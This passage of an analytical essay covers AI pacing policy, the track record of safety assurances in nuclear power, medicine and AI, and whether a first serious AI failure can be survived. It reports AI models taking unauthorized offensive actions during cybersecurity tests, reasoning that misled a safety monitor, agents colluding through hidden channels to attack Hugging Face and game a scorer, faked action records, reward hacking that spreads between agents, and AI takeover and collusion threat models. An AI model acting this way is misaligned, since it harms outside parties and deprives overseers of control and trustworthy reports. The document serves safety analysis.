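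In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argues that the odds depend on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also wants new laws, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI.

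Amodei and supporters of precaution, such as MIRI, agree that development should stop in some circumstances, but they disagree about what to assume before there is enough evidence. Amodei would continue unless he concludes that safe development is impossible, while MIRI would stop until researchers have shown that development can be made safe.

### Building the brakes

Slowing down helps only if people can tell when it is needed and are able to do it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) names three factors in developing advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but says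 he speaks only for himself.

A policy of pacing needs risk evaluation, a way to enforce limits on development, and progress in safety research. Without risk evaluation, a regulator has no basis for moving the limit. If nobody can enforce the limit, knowing where it should be makes no difference, and if safety research makes no progress, a slowdown only postpones the danger. Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research eventually, which would speed it up, but they would still need enough time to finish it.

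Carlsmith thinks the case is strongest for "building the brakes", which means making sure that people could slow development if they got clearer evidence that they had to. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down. Carlsmith replies that, in that case, their plan amounts to dying. His argument is a good reason to prepare, even though it does not show that slowing down is likely to be necessary, because people can have the ability to slow down without using it.

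In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Fist and Khan, who later counted more than 1,300 signatures on the request, also want to prepare now and slow down only if the evidence requires it. They would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are severely risky. If such research came too close to a threshold, companies would have reasons to move their people and computers to safety research or to spreading useful AI through the economy.

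Fist and Khan fear that without such preparation, politicians would respond to a crisis with much cruder measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centers. The ban would slow AI research, but it would also keep new computing power from speeding up economic growth or helping to solve society's problems. Fist and Khan also want to extend America's lead in AI to give the country more time to manage the risks, but a reader of their essay objected that this might mean speeding up the same work they may need to slow.

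Carlsmith is much less confident about restraint in practice than in theory, especially between countries. Frontier AI depends on large numbers of specialized chips from a small group of suppliers, so governments can control access to the chips. They have a much harder time seeing whether researchers are finding better algorithms. As algorithms improve, even a small number of hidden chips could be enough to build a dangerous system, which limits how long a slowdown could last.

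An international limit that changes with the evidence is also harder to run than a simple halt. Inspectors enforcing a halt only have to make sure that nobody is continuing development. Under a changing limit, they would have to judge whether a company's next system was safe before letting it proceed, which might require rival countries to share secret algorithms. Governments might also restrict AI development to very few developers to keep control of it. So although the flexibility of pacing is attractive in theory, it could make an agreement harder to negotiate than the worldwide halt MIRI wants.

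### Critics who want more restraint

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues on its behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably need China's agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

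The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see his own hand. Häggström says that the only safe course is to stop, but that Amodei in effect suggested slowing to 50 km/h in his first essay. After reading the second essay, in which Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, Häggström thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure.

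In the driving analogy, slowing down helps only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Häggström assumes that the driver cannot, as in the trial that can cause the full loss. Amodei assumes that incidents like the one at Hugging Face give enough warning. Amodei's position is reasonable for dangers that first appear in a milder form, but Häggström's is stronger for those that do not. The analogy leaves out other developers, though, and stopping one would not protect people if another could cause the same disaster.

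Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He therefore disagrees with Amodei, who would adopt a longer wait of 60 to 90 days only if rivals did the same.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts without argument that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks of much more powerful AI very small. He also criticizes Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front so that rivals copy its safety practices, saying the strategy also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's influence on its rivals justifies this.

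### Critics who want less restraint

According to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Amodei's competitors at the head of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea on the day he published his first essay. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

Governments were less willing. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Each side feared that a slowdown would help the other. An agreement that both could verify would address both fears, but Carlsmith points out that better algorithms are hard to detect.

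Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, has a more general objection. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, he said that "development is paramount" and that governments should not restrict AI because of "one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao would use regulation to make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding back the technology. That policy is reasonable where regulators can recognize an untrustworthy system before it does serious harm. But rules that covered only released products would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

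Some people who want strong rules distrust pacing when companies propose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower race, the company was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic by preserving its lead.

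Karpf's doubt applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a company under pressure from investors may underestimate its own risks. The economic theory supports Karpf's view. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee depends on a regulator setting the limit according to society's interests, and a company that set its own limit would choose a speed to suit its greater tolerance for risk.

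## What safety assurances have missed in practice

The trust a safety assurance deserves depends on how often such assurances have been wrong, and by how much. Nuclear power and medicine have long enough records to count the errors. AI has only a few years of cases, but investigators have studied some closely enough to find out what the tests missed.

### Reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers measure a reactor's safety partly by its core-damage frequency, which is how often they expect an accident to badly damage the fuel. They calculate it from a list of scenarios like Kaplan and Garrick's, using the failure rate of each safeguard. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an early example from 1966, when General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year because it expected each of three main subsystems to fail only once in a hundred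 years (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

Raju compared newer estimates with the accident record. The makers of three reactor designs planned or built in India predicted one core-damage accident every 1.4 million to 10 million reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counted eight accidents in which a significant amount of fuel had melted, or one every 1,906 reactor-years, which is roughly 700 to 5,000 times the predicted rates.

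The comparison judges new designs by accidents that happened in older reactors. Raju therefore repeated the calculation assuming that reactors had steadily become safer, by up to a factor of 50. The probability that the makers were right was still below one in a billion. That result depends partly on the limit of 50, because the gap between the predicted and observed accident rates is much larger than that, and a new design could improve safety more abruptly than the calculation assumes. But the makers cannot use operating experience to show such an improvement. By the rule of three, they would need about four million reactor-years without an accident to confirm even the least ambitious of the three predictions.

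*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, collected recent risk estimates for 61 American reactors. The average estimate was one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors of the same general type had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The observed rate is about five times the estimate, but a single accident is weak evidence. If the estimate were exactly right, there would still have been a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time.

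The world record contains more accidents, but people disagree about which ones to count:

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| World, including some experimental reactors | 11 | about 1,300 |
| World, commercial reactors, Fukushima as three accidents | 8 | 1,906 |
| World, commercial reactors, Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 2,541 |
| World, only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | about 5,000 |
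| United States only | 1 | 3,840 |
| Average estimate for American reactors | – | 20,000 |

One tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Raju counts three accidents because the total operating time includes all three reactors. That is the right count for estimating how often a reactor melts down, but one is better for estimating how often a disaster begins. Counting one accident is also safer for Raju's probabilities, which treat accidents as independent.

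Siu and colleagues' more basic objection is that a worldwide average treats all reactors as identical and unchanging, whereas the estimates for American plants differ more than tenfold, and owners have made many improvements after accidents and risk analyses. The estimates can still be tested despite the differences between plants, by adding up the accidents predicted for each plant and comparing the total with the number that happened. The changes over time are a better defense of the estimates, since today's estimates describe today's plants. Siu and colleagues reasonably reject using a world average to regulate an individual plant, but they accept that a large gap between the estimates and the record should make analysts re-examine their methods. Accidents have been 4 to 15 times as frequent, depending on the count, as the average American estimate would predict if applied worldwide.

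*Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that calculations of core damage frequency are biased towards optimism because they cannot account for links between a reactor's protections and the events that test them. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about one in 85 billion.

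Analysts knew about tsunamis but misjudged the hazard, even though the Reactor Safety Study had shown in 1975 that a single cause could disable several backups. They came closer to missing other causes altogether. The 1975 study gave fire only cursory attention, and analysts built detailed models of it after a fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They also paid little attention to reactors that were shut down or running at low power, until a French study in 1990 found that the risk could be comparable to the risk at full power. In that case, better analysis filled the gap without an accident to prompt it.

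### Medicines after approval

Medicine offers many more cases. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, tracking them until February 2017. They looked for withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the strongest warning the FDA puts on a label), and public safety communications.

*Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that 32% of the drugs had at least one safety event after approval, over a median of 11.7 years. These events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. New evidence led to the withdrawal of only about 1% of the drugs, but it changed what doctors knew about the risks of nearly a third.

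Discovery can take much longer than that. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study, which estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) approved early, on preliminary evidence, later needed a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This percentage is higher than in the study by Downing and colleagues, but it does not show that early approval doubles the risk, because most of the actions were milder warnings that Downing and colleagues did not count. Only 6 of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons.

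Drug trials miss harms largely because they are small and short. According to The Hospitalist, most trials that support an approval enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a harm that none of 1,000 patients suffers could still affect up to 3,000 people in a million, and a harm that takes a year to develop would not appear in a six-month trial.

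A trial can therefore miss even a familiar danger, such as liver damage. Downing and colleagues sorted the events by what the regulator did, not by whether anyone had suspected the harm, so their figures don't show how many harms were unsuspected and how many were suspected but misjudged. Many were probably familiar harms that occurred too rarely or developed too slowly for the trials to detect.

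### What AI developers commit to looking for

Drug regulators expect unforeseen harms and have a system for collecting reports of them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the risk-management group SaferAI examined whether AI companies had committed to anything similar. They compared the published safety frameworks of 12 companies with 65 criteria drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it.

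Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Almost all the companies scored zero on procedures for finding unknown risks, and none scored above 10%, the mark for barely acknowledging the subject. Amazon and G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 companies described a process for discovering new kinds of danger.

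Most of the frameworks cover two to four areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI and Meta explain how they choose theirs. Both require, among other things, that a risk be measurable, which excludes undiscovered dangers.

The scores describe what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI, for example, uses simulated conversations to look for misbehavior that is not yet on its list. xAI did less than it promised when it released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results that its framework called for. The reviewers chose a demanding standard, and their organization had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored. Still, all 12 companies scored near zero, which is hard to attribute to how the reviewers marked them, and outsiders had no commitment to hold any of the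 companies to.

### An update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had missed a danger in the new version, which praised users' ideas indiscriminately and encouraged their anger, suspicions and rash decisions. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

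The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and it relied on the good results and released the update. The update included several changes, one of which gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial on its own, but OpenAI suspected that together they had made the model flatter users, much as harmless faults can combine in Perrow's account of accidents.

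OpenAI's published rules for model behavior already discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the problem, but nobody had predicted that this combination of changes would make it so much worse.

The correction was quick. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, two days after the release. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. Iterative deployment worked here as its supporters intend, because ordinary users could see the fault at once and OpenAI, which ran the model on its own computers, could replace it for everyone.

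### Models that got out of their tests

In 2026, AI models did harm before their release, during safety tests. Anthropic's assessment from that September describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but usually carried on when researchers reran the exercise from earlier points.

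Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this serious. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults it found: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It had therefore predicted the kind of danger, but not its severity or the situation that would bring it out. None of its exercises had included both mixed signs of whether the setting was real and a task with no legitimate solution.

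Anthropic later showed that such a test could be built. In its simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates may not carry over to real use, partly because the models were right when they concluded that the situation was simulated.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described three of them and attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything was simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers made it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and it stopped only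 when the evidence was unambiguous.

The same reasoning would have defeated one of the safeguards, an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to review records of its models' work for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that the setting was simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. Other monitors did better, including new ones that Anthropic had built to block such actions as they happen.

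Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorized actions in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, where the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection does not explain every case.

The attack on Hugging Face in July involved far more agents (copies of a model working on their own with tools). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

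Many of these agents had been given tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, which is true of an estimated 30–40% of the tasks in that test. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer and attacked Hugging Face to learn more about how the scorer worked. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions. The investigators judged all of these to be small trials of the technique. Amodei acknowledges that the economic damage was minimal.

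Researchers had known for years that models cheat on tests, so this kind of danger was also predictable. Some of the detail was available too. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May, two months before the attack. The scale of the cooperation was new, with hundreds of agents dividing up work that probably none of them could have done alone.

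Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, using a model that had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. The broad facts are well supported, but the investigation covers what the agents did much more fully than why OpenAI failed to stop them. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions.

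### Cheating that spreads

A developer who tests agents one at a time may learn little about how they behave together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, compared the two in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its code rejected correct answers. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

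In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings.

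The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so the percentages do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

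Other researchers had already found that cheating can pass from one agent to another, and Vaid studied what makes it spread. The experiments came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, but they used simple programming tasks and models that were already on the market, so a developer could have run something like them before letting thousands of agents work at once.

### What the record leaves out

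Someone had predicted the kind of danger in each of these AI cases, but that is weak evidence that wholly unforeseen risks are rare, because after an accident it is easy to find a category broad enough to include it. "Models may cheat", for example, covers both one agent taking a shortcut and 700 agents attacking a company. A prediction that broad does little to help a developer unless it leads someone to build the right test.

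An unforeseen danger may also be causing harm that nobody has noticed. If AI harms took as long to surface as those of new drugs, many problems with models released in 2025 would not be discovered until 2029 or later, after developers had replaced those models several times. Anthropic did not find a January 2026 incident in its own files until August, because its first search had missed a set of records. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, but it looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have found other kinds of harm.

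A clean safety record can mislead. Raju recounts that a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident there at "1-in-infinity". India's reactors had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with an accident rate as high as one every 131 reactor-years.

The record also contains little about false alarms, because people investigate failures much more often than successes. About two-thirds of the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed had no safety event. Experts have also been too pessimistic. Siu and colleagues report that early nuclear risk analyses, which relied on expert judgment, overestimated the frequency of events that can start an accident. The biologists who met at Asilomar worried about laboratory accidents that never happened.

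Fears about nuclear reactors and gene splicing were exaggerated, but people learned this only because they kept using both technologies and could record the results. When a company shelves a harmless model or a regulator rejects a safe drug, nobody gains the experience that would reveal the mistake.

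## Whether the first serious failure can be survived

Nuclear engineers learned from Three Mile Island, and regulators add warnings to drugs after patients come to harm. In both cases, people survived who could study the failure and act on what they found. The deepest disagreement about unforeseen risks is over whether people could still do this after the first serious failure of very powerful AI.

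### When the first strike is final

Suppose a hidden fault strikes at an average rate of *r* per year, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation. The chance that it has struck at least once after *t* years of use is

1 − *e*⁻ʳᵗ

The chance that a fault has already caused a serious failure is also the chance that people have removed the fault, if they survive the first failure and fix its cause, or the chance of ruin, if the first failure kills everyone who could have fixed it.

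For example, let the fault strike once in 200 years on average, so that *r* is 0.005:

| Years of use | Chance the fault has struck | Average failures per year still to come, if people fix it after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.0039 |
| 200 | 63% | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.00003 |

A technology with survivable faults gets safer with use, while one with a fatal fault gets closer and closer to disaster.

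Most faults lie in between. Let *q* be the chance that a fault causes ruin the first time it strikes, and suppose people find and fix it if it doesn't. The chance that this fault ever causes ruin is then at most *q*, however long people use the technology. If *q* is 1 in 100, the risk over a thousand years of use is just under 1%, instead of 99.3%. Much of the argument about AI concerns how large *q* is for the first serious failure, and how fast it rises as systems become more powerful.

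Even if every strike is final, ruin is not inevitable if *r* keeps falling. If better engineering halved the rate every ten years, starting from 0.005, the chance of ruin over all future time would be about 7%. But engineers would have to make those improvements without ever seeing the fault strike.

### The one-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and its president, Nate Soares, think *q* is close to 1 for superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The two develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and it runs roughly as follows:

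1. If developers build an AI able to defeat them, and their methods for giving it safe goals fail, they will not get a second attempt.
2. Until then, they can test those methods only on AI that is too weak to defeat them.
3. The methods therefore have to work the first time under conditions in which nobody has tested them.
4. Methods that people understand poorly seldom work the first time under new conditions.

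*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a gap "between before and after", in a passage that Adler quotes in a review of the book. The gap separates the period when the AI cannot kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals from the period when it can.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, explains why he expects the gap to matter so much. Lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because even though he may be the same person, only the larger sum is worth stealing. For the same reason, MIRI distrusts the good behavior of AI that is still too weak to seize power.

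Yudkowsky's main engineering example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. It lost contact with the probe in 1993, after 330 days in space and three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve for months, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky points out that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe.

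He claims that researchers may not learn enough from experiments on weaker AI, though critics have often answered him as if he had said they would learn nothing. Switching to theory or building tools to read a model's internal workings would not avoid the problem, because both also rely on observations of a world without superintelligence. Every plan for aligning a superintelligence extrapolates to conditions that nobody has tested.

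That claim is correct, but it is also true of many first attempts that succeeded. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), gives the example of the moon landing. He also points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water gets only one try at not being poisoned, and nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. A reader of *Irretrievability* made a similar point about another of Yudkowsky's examples, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion in 1940, by noting that Germany also had only one try and its plan worked.

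A mistake is final when there is only one try, but that doesn't make it likely. Its likelihood depends mainly on how closely the practice resembles the real attempt. Yudkowsky has a strong argument here, since NASA could at least describe the conditions its probes would meet, and nobody can yet describe how a superintelligence would think. But his analogies to space probes and fortresses cannot show how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI will apply to a superintelligence, which is what he and his critics disagree about.

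### Failures come in sizes

*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an alignment researcher's reply to the book, predicts that a long series of failures, each worse than the last, would come before a fatal one. Companies already use AI models for short programming tasks and are giving them longer and more important work. The first serious failure would be fatal only if generation after generation of models hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which the researcher finds very unlikely. An early model would also have to care enough about a takeover by its successors to stay quiet for their sake.

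One reader replied that the warnings would stop if AIs could reliably hide bad intentions at a level of ability far below the one they need to take over. AIs between those two levels would pass every test, even if they had bad intentions. Researchers could catch only the models that are bad at hiding, which may differ in important ways from those that are good at it.

Another reader noted that an AI might act early, with only a 10% chance of success, if it expected a more capable model to replace it, and that would give people a warning. Whether they get this warning depends partly on whether AIs treat later models as rivals or allies. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents gave up their own chance of success to help others, which is a reason to doubt that self-interest would lead a bad model to act early. But those agents were working on similar tasks at the same time, and an AI may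 be less willing to make sacrifices for a successor with different goals.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests making each extrapolation smaller. People would align an AI about as capable as themselves, that AI would align a slightly more capable successor, and so on. Smaller steps make each handover easier but require more handovers. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the intended goals, and nobody corrects the errors, the chance that 50 in a row succeed is about 60%. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number, so it reduces the total risk only if it cuts the chance of error at each step by more than half or lets people notice errors between steps.

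### Many defenders

A failure of one AI system need not be fatal if others can stop it. Carlsmith thinks people should spread power widely and keep improving defenses to try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over the world. If they succeed, an AI with bad goals could still do serious damage, but people will survive to study it.

Carlsmith thinks it would be harder to prevent a group of AIs from taking over together. People would probably need capable AIs to guard against hackers using capable AI, and to supervise AI assistants whose work people could not follow. These AIs could then join the systems they were supposed to guard against or supervise. One precaution is to prevent AIs from communicating privately, but this failed with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

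AIs could also overwhelm people without cooperating. If one escapes from its developer and another escapes six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then. But people may not be able to cope if a war or disaster gives many AIs the chance to escape in the same week.

Yudkowsky replies that any arrangement of AIs guarding each other is still a single try, because everyone dies if the whole arrangement fails. He compares such schemes to wings, which hold an aircraft up but don't remove gravity. This is true, but wings still greatly reduce how often aircraft fall. Effective guards similarly lower *q* for each individual system, which gives people failures to learn from. The remaining danger is that all the guards fail together, which is much more likely if they are copies of one model with the same faults.

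### Could safety work make the fall worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work may be dangerous, though both sides of this argument usually assume that it helps at least a little. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

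The version of the argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will eventually suffer a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work increases the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

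Suppose that without safety work, AI soon causes a disaster that kills 10,000 people. With safety work, there may be no disaster, but if there is one, a more powerful system kills 10 million. Safety work then has to prevent a disaster more than 99.9% of the time to reduce expected deaths. The argument does not apply to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

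One response is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. They also think near-perfect control is far harder to achieve than random destruction. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not make a failure certain. If the risk falls fast enough, as in the example where the failure rate halves every ten years, the total risk can stay small.

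The argument is even weaker about what happens after an early disaster. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI developers would still have their chips, methods and most of their staff, so they could soon return to their previous level. If they did, neglecting safety would lead to the first 10,000 deaths without preventing the 10 million.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning in another example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be a bigger one, but you should obviously do it. But they argue that a catastrophe from AI is less certain than the later attacks, and that an early disaster might lead people to take more care. So neglecting safety could help only if a disaster that killed thousands changed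 what developers did next, and nobody can rely on that happening.

The argument is still a useful warning about safety work that resembles chalk, such as training that makes a model behave well just long enough for its developer to build a more dangerous one. Cappelen and colleagues are more favorable to measures that resemble handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also give a falling climber something to grab. A reliable way to detect and shut down a misbehaving model would be one such measure. A limit on how powerful AI may become would protect better against the problem they describe, because it would keep the climb low enough that people could survive a fall.

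### Chlorofluorocarbons

Two older cases show how people survived dangers they had not foreseen. Manufacturers began producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s for uses such as refrigeration, largely because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

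Even this warning did not cover the worst of the damage. Scientists expected chlorine to destroy ozone mainly at heights of 25 to 50 kilometers, above most of the ozone layer. In 1985 British researchers reported that more than half the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, much of it from lower down. In *The Ozone Hole*, Paul Crutzen (2004), who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, explains that nobody had predicted this because five conditions had to coincide, including air cold enough to form icy particles and the return of sunlight after the polar night. The loss also grew with the square of the reactive chlorine level, so six times the natural level caused 36 times the loss.

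Scientists identified the main causes of the Antarctic ozone loss within about two years, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of CFCs. Rowland (1996) reports in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)* that concentrations of some CFCs had stopped rising by the mid-1990s. He still expected large ozone losses over Antarctica every spring until the middle of the 21st century, because nobody can remove the CFCs already in the air. One common type lasts about 50 years on average, so more than a third of it remains half a century after its release.

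People contained the harm partly because they were well prepared. British scientists had carefully measured Antarctic ozone for decades, and other researchers had already studied whether supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer. People were also lucky that CFCs contain chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Crutzen observed that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s. Chemists would probably not yet have known enough to find the cause, and manufacturers would have had no more reason to worry than they had about CFCs.

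### Castle Bravo

The CFC problem took decades to develop, but the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb, had no time to react. They expected a blast of 6 megatons when they tested it on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954, but it produced 15. As Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, the designers believed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb, would play no part in the explosion. Instead it turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, which greatly increased the yield. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed.

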